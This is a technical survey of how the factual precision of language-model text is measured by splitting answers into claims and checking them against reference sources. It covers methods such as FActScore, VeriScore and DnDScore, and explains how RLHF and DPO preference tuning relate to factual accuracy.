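# Measuring the factuality of language model text against reference sources, and what preference tuning does to it

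## Factual claims, references and preference tuning

Large language models are programs that continue the text they receive, using patterns learned from very large collections of writing. When asked for a biography or an account of a disease, they produce fluent paragraphs that often mix true and false statements. To evaluate factuality, researchers split a text into short statements, check each one against a source they trust, such as Wikipedia, and report the share that the source supports. They can also use this measurement to study how a model's accuracy changes when developers train it to give the answers people prefer, as they do with most chatbots.

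A small example shows the problem. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, asked a version of Llama-1-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, for a biography of the film-maker Greta Gerwig. The answer, in close paraphrase:

> Gerwig is an American actress and filmmaker, born and brought up in Sacramento, California. Her interest in the film industry dates from 2002, when she was at the San Francisco Art Institute. She got her start in 2006 with a starring role in *The Off Hours*. Among her other films are *Frances Ha*, *Mistress America* and *20th Century Women*. In 2018 she directed *Lady Bird*, to wide acclaim, with a Golden Globe nomination and a Tony nomination for directing, plus Oscar and BAFTA nominations for the film.

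Most of this is right. Gerwig comes from Sacramento and acted in those three films, and *Lady Bird* received Oscar and BAFTA nominations. But she went to Barnard College, not to an art school in San Francisco. *The Off Hours* came out in 2011, with Amy Seimetz in the lead. *Lady Bird* came out in 2017, Gerwig's Golden Globe nomination for it was for the screenplay, and the Tonys honour theatre, not film. A reader would struggle to confirm or refute the claim about an interest dating from 2002.

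What single verdict would fit the whole passage? "False" is defensible, since the passage contains falsehoods, but "false" would fit equally well a biography with the wrong birthplace, the wrong profession and six invented films. "Mostly true" is kinder and gives no hint of which parts to distrust. A hand count gives about nineteen separate claims, thirteen of them sound, or 68%. (Someone else might well split the sentences differently and land on another total.)

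Labelling each sentence as supported or unsupported doesn't help much, because one sentence can contain both kinds of information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, found the two mixed in 40% of the ChatGPT sentences they examined. ChatGPT's sentences carried 4.4 pieces of information on average. Earlier researchers had tried a "partially supported" label, but annotators can reasonably disagree about what counts as partial. Others failed any text with a single unsupported piece. Min and colleagues point out that this rule gives a score of zero both to a passage with two thirds of its claims supported and to one with only a tenth supported.

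### Factuality, faithfulness, truthfulness and calibration

People use the word "hallucination" for several different failings, and a model can be free of one while full of another.

Factuality is agreement with the world. *CHAIR* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, counts as a factuality error any statement that conflicts with verifiable facts or can't be verified, and gives the example of a model that names Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. A sentence can't be compared with the world directly, so evaluators have to choose a reference, a body of text that stands in for the world. Min and colleagues say openly that they test whether a source its users trust supports a claim, not whether the claim is true everywhere and for everyone. They call a claim that fails this test "unsupported", whether the reference contradicts it or never mentions the matter. A count of unsupported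 claims therefore doesn't separate the two cases. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, draws a similar distinction within factuality errors, between inconsistency with established knowledge, which it describes as the most common kind, and fabrication. In the Gerwig passage, the art school is a contradiction, while the awakening of 2002 may only be missing from the record.

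Faithfulness is agreement with what the user supplied, usually a document in the prompt. If someone asks a model to summarize the Gerwig biography, the sentence "Gerwig studied at Barnard College" is factual but unfaithful, while "Gerwig studied at the San Francisco Art Institute" is faithful but false. Often a sentence fails both tests. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the summary says the agency rejected it. *CHAIR* notes that the practical difference lies in what a checker needs. A checker can catch an unfaithful sentence by comparing the output with the input, but when a question comes with no document, the checker needs evidence from somewhere else.

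The term "hallucination" is used loosely, which matters when comparing published hallucination rates. Tian and colleagues observe that in work on summarization and translation, an output can count as a hallucination because the source text doesn't support it, even when it is factual. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, defines a faithfulness error as misreading the question. It also labels cautious answers "no hallucination", and its annotators can give the same label to a partly inaccurate answer if they write down the inaccurate part. *A comprehensive taxonomy* describes a field with several overlapping classification schemes and no agreed one.

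Truthfulness, in its narrow sense, means not repeating common misconceptions. Systems that learn by imitation are especially prone to repeating them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should be aware of it, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers. The invented art school is a different kind of error. Gerwig's attendance there is not a popular belief, so a model could score well on a test of popular myths and still write biographies like the one above. These terms are also used inconsistently. Tian and colleagues use "truthfulness score" for an estimate of factuality, while *HACK* (2025) cites a distinction that Evans and colleagues drew in 2021 between non-truthfulness, meaning any factually wrong answer, and dishonesty, meaning an answer at odds with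 the model's own "beliefs".

A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. A calibrated model can still be wrong often, provided its confidence is low on the questions it gets wrong. Tian and colleagues rely on the looser property that a large model's confidence in an answer correlates highly with the chance that the answer is correct. A model whose confidence was always twenty percentage points too high could have this property without being calibrated. One way to estimate confidence is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how often it gives its most common answer. The finished text doesn't show this confidence; the Gerwig biography mentions *Frances Ha* and *The Off Hours* in the same flat tone.

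### From pre-training to human feedback

A model produces such a passage partly because of how developers train it, which they do in stages.

Developers first pre-train the model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to whatever comes next. The model learns a great deal about the world this way, but the objective rewards likely text, which isn't the same as true text. Tian and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?", to which the answer is Paris. A model that almost always continued with "idk, probably Paris?" would almost always be correct, but it would incur a very large loss whenever the training data continued in any other way. A model that spread its probability over many phrasings and many places, including Antarctica, would name the wrong birthplace more often, but it would probably incur a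 much smaller loss because it would have given some probability to every continuation that appeared.

In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue training the model on example answers chosen or written for a particular task, such as dialogue or summarization. The model still learns by imitation, but from better text than in the first stage. The Gerwig biography came from an SFT model.

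Good examples are expensive, though. Rafailov and colleagues remark that it's often easier to collect judgments of which answer is better than to collect expert demonstrations, and the third stage, preference tuning, exploits this. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The SFT model produces two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices developers train a second network, the reward model, which assigns each answer a numerical score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption about how scores relate to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

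$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers the first answer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for the first answer gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training the reward model means finding scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

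Developers then tune the language model itself to earn high scores, subject to a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which tuning began, normally the SFT model. The literature calls this copy the "reference model", but "starting model" avoids confusion with reference sources such as Wikipedia. The first term is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution of answers has moved from the old one, and is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

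The penalty is used because the reward model only approximates human judgment. It learned from answers that the starting model produced, and Rafailov and colleagues explain that it is accurate only for similar answers. If the language model moves too far from the starting model, it may find answers that score well because of some quirk of the reward model, a failure known as overoptimization. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring replies.

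### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is awkward to run because it requires training several models and repeatedly sampling answers from one of them during training. A poorly trained reward model can also badly damage the result, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model.

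The derivation is short. For any reward $r$, the penalized objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right)$$

In words, the best model takes the starting model's probabilities and tilts them towards answers with high reward, and the tilt is gentler when $\beta$ is large. $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is hopelessly expensive. But the formula also works backwards, giving the reward in terms of the model:

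$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains contains nothing except probabilities that a language model can supply. Write $\rho(y)$ for an answer's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the starting model:

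$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The DPO loss is then:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Each item in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ is a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ (w for "wins") and a dispreferred answer $y_l$ (l for "loses"). The ratio $\rho(y_w)$ is the preferred answer's current probability divided by its probability before tuning, and $\rho(y_l)$ is the same ratio for the dispreferred answer. The logarithms of these ratios, multiplied by $\beta$, act as the two answers' rewards. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the rewards into the probability that $y_w$ is preferred to $y_l$. The negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the pairs.

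At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1, the gap is zero and the loss is 0.693. Suppose that training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's. With $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls only to about 0.63; with $\beta = 0.5$ it falls to about 0.41. A larger $\beta$ therefore reduces the loss more for the same small change, which leaves less pressure on the model to keep drifting. This is how the formula keeps the effect of the KL penalty without an explicit KL term, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also points out. The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall while both answers become less probable, as long as the loser's probability falls by a larger factor.

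Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger adjustment for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

The DPO loss depends on which answer a person or program marked as better, not on whether the answer is true. If people prefer the more engaging of two biographies, DPO raises the probability of that biography, including its invented art school. Tian and colleagues instead had a program mark as better the biography with the larger share of supported claims, so the same loss pushes the model towards accuracy. Producing those labels, or measuring how ordinary preference tuning has changed a model's accuracy, requires scoring text claim by claim.

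### Checking a text claim by claim

The procedure has three steps. The first, decomposition, splits the text into atomic claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information. The last sentence about Gerwig yields "Gerwig directed *Lady Bird*", "Gerwig received a Tony nomination" and several more. The second step searches the reference for passages relevant to each claim, perhaps in the Wikipedia article on the film. In the third, a verifier, either a person or another model, uses those passages to decide whether the reference supports the claim.

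The method comes from fact verification, a line of research built on datasets such as FEVER (Thorne and colleagues, 2018), in which systems check single claims against a source such as Wikipedia. Min and colleagues applied the idea to long passages written by models rather than isolated sentences written by people. A passage's factual precision is the share of its claims that the reference supports. Their measure, FActScore, is a model's average factual precision over the prompts it doesn't decline.

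## How a text is divided into claims

Factual precision is the fraction of a text's claims that the reference source supports, so how the text is split into claims determines the denominator. In FActScore and most of the methods that followed it, a language model splits the text one sentence at a time. Min and colleagues' prompt for FActScore consists of eight worked examples and an instruction to break the sentence into independent facts.

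*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) draws on philosophy to define an atomic claim more precisely than "one piece of information". For Bertrand Russell, an atomic fact was an individual having some property, or a relation between individuals. Semanticists in the tradition of Donald Davidson count events as individuals too. On this view, each claim should state one property of one thing, or one relation between two things. "Gerwig is a filmmaker" meets this definition, but "Gerwig directed *Lady Bird* in 2017" does not, because it connects the event of directing to both a film and a year.

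Their example of what can go wrong is the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. A good decomposition gives four claims (mathematician, philosopher, food critic, French), of which two are true, so the sentence scores 50%. A coarser one gives "Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Babbage was a philosopher and food critic", which both contain an error, so the score is 0%. A decomposer that returned only "Babbage was a mathematician" would give 100%. A decomposer might also add claims that aren't in the sentence, such as that Babbage was an engineer. He was one, so a verifier would wrongly credit the writer with that fact.

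Those decompositions are bad, but two reasonable ones can also differ. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) ran different prompts on a sentence that credits the actor Liam Neeson's breakthrough in the mid-1990s to a starring part in Steven Spielberg's *Schindler's List*. Suppose a strict verifier rejects the date, because the film came out in 1993, and accepts everything else.

| First decomposition | Second decomposition |
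|---|---|
| He gained recognition in the mid-1990s (rejected) | He gained recognition |
| He gained recognition for his starring role | He gained recognition in the mid-1990s (rejected) |
| His starring role was in *Schindler's List* | His recognition was for a starring role |
| *Schindler's List* is a film | His starring role was in *Schindler's List* |
| Steven Spielberg directed *Schindler's List* | *Schindler's List* is a film |
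| He gained recognition for the role in the mid-1990s (rejected) | Steven Spielberg directed *Schindler's List* |
| | The film contributed to his recognition |
| | "The mid-1990s" means the years around 1995 |
| **4 of 6: 67%** | **7 of 8: 88%** |

The sentence contains only one mistake, but it counts twice in the first list because that list repeats the date. The second list includes a remark on the meaning of "mid-1990s" that a biography doesn't need, which makes the mistake a smaller share of the claims.

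To see how much this matters over many texts, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues took the biographies that Min and colleagues had released, 500 from each of twelve models, and changed only the decomposer. The FActScore changed with it. They also proposed comparing decomposers by DecompScore, which counts how many claims per biography the original sentence supports. Their own prompt, with examples split by hand along Russell's lines, produced 42.3 such claims per biography. Min and colleagues' prompt produced about 32, and a prompt from an earlier dataset called WiCE produced only 20.0. A higher count suggests finer splitting and fewer omissions, but the score also rises when a decomposer states the same thing in several ways. The second Neeson list scores higher than the first partly because of its padding.

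### Sentences that resist splitting

Biographies are easy to split into claims because most of their sentences link one person to dates, places and works. Other kinds of sentences lose part of their meaning when they are split.

Splitting a sentence into claims can hide an error by removing the words that connect them. "Gerwig directed *Little Women* and then *Lady Bird*" is false because *Lady Bird* came first, but "Gerwig directed *Little Women*" and "Gerwig directed *Lady Bird*" are both true. Similarly, a decomposer can keep two true events and drop a false "because" between them. Dropping a condition can instead introduce an error, by making a claim stronger than the original. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, give the example of an answer which says that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. The decomposer they examined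 kept the fall in price but left out the condition.

Splitting a sentence into claims can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, split a sentence about Albert Einstein's theory of special relativity and his Nobel Prize, and the second claim became "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921," which can't be checked without knowing who "he" is. An automatic test for lost names doesn't necessarily catch this. Theirs checked that every name in the sentence appeared somewhere in the list of claims, and the list passed because the first claim contained "Albert Einstein." They needed a separate check on each claim to catch the pronoun, and a repair program then replaced "He" with the name. Even a full name may not be enough if two people share it, because the verifier may fetch the wrong person's article.

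An opinion such as "Gerwig is the finest director of her generation" grammatically contains one piece of information, but it can't be checked against an encyclopedia. If the decomposer passes such opinions on, the verifier will probably label them unsupported, and an answer full of recommendations will appear to be full of mistakes.

Hedged statements are even harder to divide into claims. A decomposer can reduce "Gerwig was probably born in Sacramento" to "Gerwig was born in Sacramento", but that is a stronger claim than the writer made, and scoring it gives a model no credit for hedging. If the decomposer keeps "probably", it's unclear what evidence would count against the claim. For example, if she was born in Fresno, it could still have been true that she was probably born in Sacramento.

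Finally, a claim may only restate another. "Gerwig is a filmmaker" adds nothing to "Gerwig directed *Lady Bird*", but both enter the count.

### Rewriting claims to stand alone

If a claim has lost a referent, the referent can be put back, which researchers call decontextualization. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze did this with Gunjal and Durrett's method, Molecular Facts. A language model first lists whatever is ambiguous in the claim, then rewrites the claim to remove the ambiguity while adding as little as possible. For example, "He gained recognition in the mid-1990s" becomes a statement about "Liam Neeson, the actor from Northern Ireland".

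The rewritten claim is easier to look up, but it's no longer atomic because it now includes Neeson's name, profession and origin as well as the fact being checked. If an added detail is wrong, a verifier may reject a claim whose original content was right. In *DnDScore*'s example, "He was a director" becomes the claim that Quentin Tarantino was an influential director of the 1930s, so the verifier is no longer checking only whether he directs films.

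Having the model rewrite the whole sentence before splitting it, instead of splitting first, causes repetition. The model can then extract the same background ("Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker") as a separate claim from multiple sentences, and each copy receives credit.

DnDScore keeps both forms of each claim. In a single call, a language model lists the bare claims, each with its stand-alone version. The verifier receives both versions and the source document, and is told to judge only the bare claim and use the stand-alone version as context. Wanner and colleagues tested this and the simpler arrangements on the same released biographies from twelve models. The table gives averages over those models.

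| Preparation of the claims | Verifier also sees context? | Claims per biography | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting only | No | 43.5 | 33.0% |
| Splitting, then rewriting | No | 43.5 | 46.0% |
| Rewriting the sentence, then splitting | No | 45.5 | 44.6% |
| Splitting and rewriting in one call | Yes | 36.0 | 51.6% |
| Rewriting the sentence, then splitting | Yes | 45.5 | 61.5% |

The first two rows use the same claims, and filling in their referents raises the score by 13 points. The third and last rows also use identical claims, and showing the verifier the rewritten sentence they came from raises the score by another 17 points. Much of the shortfall in the first score must therefore come from claims that the verifier couldn't interpret, not from mistakes in the biographies. But the spread alone doesn't show which score is most accurate, since a verifier that relies too heavily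 on the supplied context would also give higher scores. The spread does mean that FActScores of 45% from one laboratory and 60% from another may describe equally accurate models, if the laboratories prepared their claims differently.

### Extracting only what can be checked

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) disputes FActScore's assumption that evidence could prove or disprove every claim in a text. The assumption roughly holds for biographies but fails for advice, explanations and stories, which mix facts with suggestions and opinions.

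Their decomposer therefore extracts only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor, quotes the original definition of a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with any necessary modifiers, such as time and place, and can be checked against a reliable outside source. The model reads each sentence with the three before it and the one after, so it can resolve pronouns in the same pass. It leaves out opinions. Each remaining claim goes to a search engine as a query, and a verifier judges the claim against the results.

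Human evaluators compared VeriScore's extracted claims with those of competing methods on eight kinds of long text, and found VeriScore's more sensible. Song and colleagues then scored sixteen models and found that a model's result on biographies didn't necessarily carry over to other tasks, such as long answers to questions. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure.

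When unverifiable statements are excluded, factual precision describes only the checkable content of an answer. An answer with nine opinions and one correct date has a precision of 100%, which is misleading as a description of the whole answer. VeriScore's final score would be lower, because it combines precision with the number of supported claims relative to the number expected for that kind of prompt.

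VeriScore also produces far fewer claims than FActScore. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) gave both methods' prompts to the same small Llama model and measured how well a fixed verifier reproduced known labels using the resulting claims. Averaged over six test settings, the FActScore prompt produced 22.9 claims per text and the VeriScore prompt 8.3. Accuracy, measured as macro-F1 (which weighs performance on supported and unsupported texts equally), was 65.5% with the FActScore prompt and 69.8% with the VeriScore prompt. DyDecomp, which leaves text nearly whole at 1.7 claims, reached about 65.9%. Their own trained decomposer did best, reaching 71.75% with 8.1 claims. These results suggest that splitting text too finely reduces accuracy about as much as hardly splitting it.

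Part of the penalty for fine splitting comes from the scoring rule. In the four settings built on biographies, a passage counts as supported only if the verifier accepts every claim in it. For single sentences from one source, the FActScore prompt produced an average of 10.8 claims and the VeriScore prompt 2.5. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, independently. It would then accept a wholly true sentence about 93% of the time if the sentence were split into 2.5 claims, but only 72% of the time if it were split into 10.8. The FActScore metric averages over claims instead, so the same error rate would lower a wholly true sentence's expected score by three percentage points however finely it was split.

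### Recovering conditions and relations

Neither rewriting names nor removing opinions restores the lost "if" in the gold example. To find out how common such losses are, Liu and colleagues ran two models' answers to 14 real user prompts through the decomposer of SAFE, a method by Wei and colleagues that checks claims with Google Search. Four annotators then examined all 451 resulting claims.

They judged 12.7% of the claims incomplete, meaning that a reader would need more context to interpret them correctly. About half of these had lost a condition, 38% contained an ambiguous reference, and 6% made a comparison with one side missing. Resolving ambiguous names, the repair that had received the most attention, therefore addresses well under half of the incomplete claims. These percentages are based on small numbers, since 12.7% of 451 claims is about 57. The scheme has no separate category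 for lost hedges. Each answer also contained an average of 1.24 relations of time, cause or condition that appeared in none of the claims extracted from it, which averaged 24.5 per answer.

Their system, VeriFact, adds a repair stage between splitting and checking:

1. SAFE's decomposer splits the answer.
2. Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5) look for incomplete claims, and give the type of each fault and a reason.
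3. A word-matching program finds stretches of the answer that no claim covers, and the same three models decide whether a stretch expresses an order of events, a cause or a condition.
4. A language model rewrites each incomplete claim with its missing context, and writes a new claim for each missing relation.
5. A verifier checks the revised list against search results.

No single model was good at finding faults. The models' agreement with the human annotators averaged 0.33 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. VeriFact therefore acts on a fault if any of the three models reports it. This caught 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing relations that people had marked. It also produces false alarms, but rewriting a claim that was already complete should do little harm.

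For the main test they chose answers in which SAFE's decomposer often went wrong, and had annotators correct the claims by hand. VeriFact's final list covered 87.1% of the human-written claims, against 77.5% for SAFE and 60.0% for FActScore. Only 22.5% of VeriFact's claims were still incomplete, compared with 56.7% of SAFE's and 70.4% of FActScore's, and missing relations fell from 1.22 per answer under SAFE to 0.76. The incompleteness figures deserve some suspicion, because GPT-4o did the counting, with the same prompt that VeriFact uses to find faults. A version without GPT-4o among its three judges still got down to 26.3%, so the advantage isn't merely a matter of a model approving its own work. (The same paper introduces a benchmark for factual recall, a separate question.)

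When annotators restored the missing context to incomplete claims by hand, the verifier's verdict changed for 24.9% of them. Fewer claims were supported and more were contradicted, so a decomposer that drops context tends to inflate the model's score. If the same rate held for the first sample, where one claim in eight was incomplete, about 3% of all claims would change verdict. That is a modest error in an overall average, but the affected claims are concentrated in conditional and comparative statements, where a reader might most want to know whether the model is right.

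### Trivial and repeated claims

A model can also raise its factual precision without learning anything, by adding trivial claims. If a biography makes ten claims and five are supported, its precision is 50%. Adding ten supported claims as trivial as "Gerwig is a person" and "Gerwig has made films" raises its precision to 75%, though all five errors remain.

In *Core* (2024), Jiang and colleagues found that popular measures of this type often give high scores to obvious or repetitive text. They proposed a filter between the decomposer and the verifier that selects claims that are informative and don't duplicate one another. The filter works with different decomposers and made the measures harder to inflate by repetition. They recommend it especially where a model can optimize against the measure, such as when developers use factuality scores in training.

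Ordinary biographies seem much less affected. When Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze repeated their comparison with Core, it discarded between 38% and 52% of the claims, depending on how they had prepared them, but the scores changed little. The score for splitting alone fell from 33.0% to 32.3%. The largest drop, from 44.6% to 40.9%, came when the model had rewritten sentences before splitting them, which is the method most likely to copy background from claim to claim. Nearly half the claims can therefore be redundant without much effect on the average, as long as the redundant ones are right about as often as the others. Padding breaks this condition because a writer who pads will choose claims that are sure to be true.

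Simpler filters only remove duplicates. Tran and colleagues compare numerical representations of the claims' meanings and remove one of any pair whose similarity is at least 0.92, on a scale where identical claims score 1. This removes paraphrases, but it would keep "Gerwig is a person" if no other claim in the list resembled it.

### Should the text be split at all?

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) argues that these repairs leave the underlying problem in place, because decomposition itself adds noise by splitting sentences too finely and letting their meaning shift. It also argues that a sentence worth checking is often self-contained enough to judge as it stands.

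ElementCheck first discards sentences with nothing to verify, such as opinions and instructions. In each remaining sentence, a language model marks pairs of entities that the wording explicitly links, and these pairs form a small graph. If the graph is connected and no two entities are more than three links apart, a verifier judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise, the verifier judges each link separately, with the full sentence as context. If some links remain uncertain and none is refuted, the system writes a fuller claim that covers the uncertain ones and searches again. Of the connected graphs, 88.6% were within the three-link limit.

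Wang and colleagues tested the system on 5,020 sentences from 380 model answers, and on two specialist datasets. It had the best average result across five underlying models, after an adjustment for how many sentences each method covered. This supports using the system to detect sentences with errors. It doesn't replace a claim-level score, because a single refuted connection marks the whole sentence as wrong, even if the rest is right.

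Grading by sentence gives much lower scores than grading by claim. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) graded the same biographies both ways in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. For GPT-4o, 79% of claims were correct but only 53% of sentences; for the smaller GPT-4o mini, the figures were 65% and 35%. The claim figures leave out subjective claims, while the sentence figures include every sentence. Two grading models also agreed more often on claims (89–92%) than on sentences (82–85%), in samples with equal numbers of right and wrong items.

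*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) splits statements into parts but keeps the context attached. Its example is the statement that France has 64.5 million people as of 2026, not counting its overseas departments. VeriScore keeps all this in one claim, so a wrong year makes the whole claim unsupported. TriQua stores a core statement (France has a population of 64.5 million) with two qualifiers, the date and the exclusion. The verifier sees all three parts together and marks which are wrong. Each part counts as one unit, so a statement with a wrong year scores two out of three. TriQua also counts a repeated unit only once. If a sentence reports that Ronaldo won two trophies while playing for Corinthians, the club may appear as a qualifier to both victories, and a mistake about it would otherwise count twice.

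TriQua's rule treats all such claims alike, but partial credit is easier to defend for some than for others. A population figure only means something for a particular date, so someone who gives the 2026 figure for 1950 has got the 1950 population wrong. Partial credit is easier to defend for "Gerwig directed *Lady Bird* in 2018", because she did direct the film, whatever the year.

In practice, TriQua's gain was small. On 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had already graded claim by claim, its scores differed from the human scores by an average of 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the underlying model, compared with 8.7 to 9.0 for VeriScore. RefChecker, which uses statements without qualifiers, correlated with the human scores about as well as TriQua did in most comparisons. Some other kinds of text would be a harder test of a method for preserving context than biographies are,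 and the human graders had counted small units, which may favour a method that does the same.

A manual check published by Bouchard and colleagues in February 2026 is the most direct evidence on whether current decomposers distort text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, had split fifteen answers into 410 claims, with instructions to make each one stand alone. Two of the researchers compared every claim with the answer it came from and found 409 (99.8%) faithful to it. Thirteen claims (3.2%) were accurate but needed context to make sense, and three claims were missing from the list. These results are far better than the rates of incompleteness in the VeriFact study, and they make the objection that splitting routinely distorts meaning look weak, at least for a capable model with a careful prompt.

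The two studies tested different things, though. The fifteen answers were biographies and accounts of chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, in which conditions and comparisons are probably rarer than in the everyday questions that Liu, Zhang and colleagues used. The check on those fifteen answers also had no criterion for redundancy, so a list could pass even if it repeated the same fact. A claim can make sense on its own and still omit part of the original meaning. "The price of gold could fall by 20–50%" is clear without the surrounding text, and only a reader who compares it closely with the original will notice that the mention of jewellery is missing.

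## Factual precision and the FActScore study

After a decomposer has listed a text's claims and a verifier has labelled them, the labels still have to become a score. Min and colleagues do this in two steps. The first gives the factual precision of a single text $y$:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_y}\mathbb{I}\big[a \text{ is supported by } \mathcal{C}\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_y$ is the list of claims in the text, $|\mathcal{A}_y|$ is the number of claims, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the reference. The term $\mathbb{I}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if a claim is supported and 0 otherwise. The result is the share of supported claims, as in the hand count for the Gerwig biography.

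The second step averages this over many prompts:

$$\text{FActScore}(\mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\big[f(\mathcal{M}_x)\mid \mathcal{M}_x \text{ responds}\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of prompts, and $\mathcal{M}_x$ is the model's answer to prompt $x$. The condition after the vertical bar excludes prompts that the model declines to answer. Neither formula counts the facts that a text leaves out.

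Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind the definition:

1. Whether the reference supports a claim is beyond debate.
2. Every claim in a text is equally important.
3. Pieces of information in the reference don't conflict or overlap with each other.

The FActScore study checks biographies against Wikipedia because the researchers thought its assumptions held reasonably well there. They warn against using FActScore where the facts are nuanced or debatable.

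### Averaging texts or pooling claims

FActScore gives every text the same weight, however long it is. An evaluator could instead put the claims from all the texts into one pool and report the share that the reference supports. The results can differ a good deal. Suppose two models each write a short biography with 10 claims and a long one with 40:

| | Supported in the short text | Supported in the long text | Average of the two texts | All 50 claims pooled |
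|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 of 10 (90%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 65% | 50% |
| Model B | 6 of 10 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 60% | 60% |

Model A has higher average precision but lower pooled precision. The average estimates how accurate a randomly chosen biography is, while the pooled figure estimates how likely a randomly chosen claim from all the biographies is to be supported. Longer biographies contribute more claims to the pool, so a model that writes at length about people it is often wrong about scores lower on the pooled figure. The two figures are equal if precision is uncorrelated with length.

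Descriptions of the metric are sometimes unclear about whether it averages scores over texts or pools the claims from all texts. *OpenFActScore* (2025), which presents an open-source version of the method, describes the score as the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims, which suggests pooling. The original formula averages over texts, as does the original code, a copy of which is on uithub.

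By default, the package that Min and colleagues released lowers the score of any text with fewer than ten claims, a penalty that is not in the formula. The package reports the unpenalized score separately, so two people can run it on the same texts and quote different numbers.

### The human study of 2023

To obtain the first FActScores, Min and colleagues paid people to check biographies by hand. They drew 183 people from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, choosing only those with a Wikipedia page. They sorted candidates into five levels of rarity and four world regions, then sampled about nine people from each of the 20 combinations. They measured rarity by how often the person was mentioned in Wikipedia or how many views the person's page received, whichever was larger. This number was below 100 for the rarest group and at least 100,000 for the most prominent.

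The researchers gave three commercial systems the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by a person's name. InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both from OpenAI, answered without using a search engine, while PerplexityAI combined a language model with one. After the researchers removed refusals, roughly 505 biographies remained.

InstructGPT drafted the lists of claims and one group of freelancers corrected them, splitting claims in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. A second group labelled each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant, using only English Wikipedia. This group had fact-checking experience and had passed a two-hour qualification test. Freelancers earned $15 to $25 an hour, and the work cost about $4 per text.

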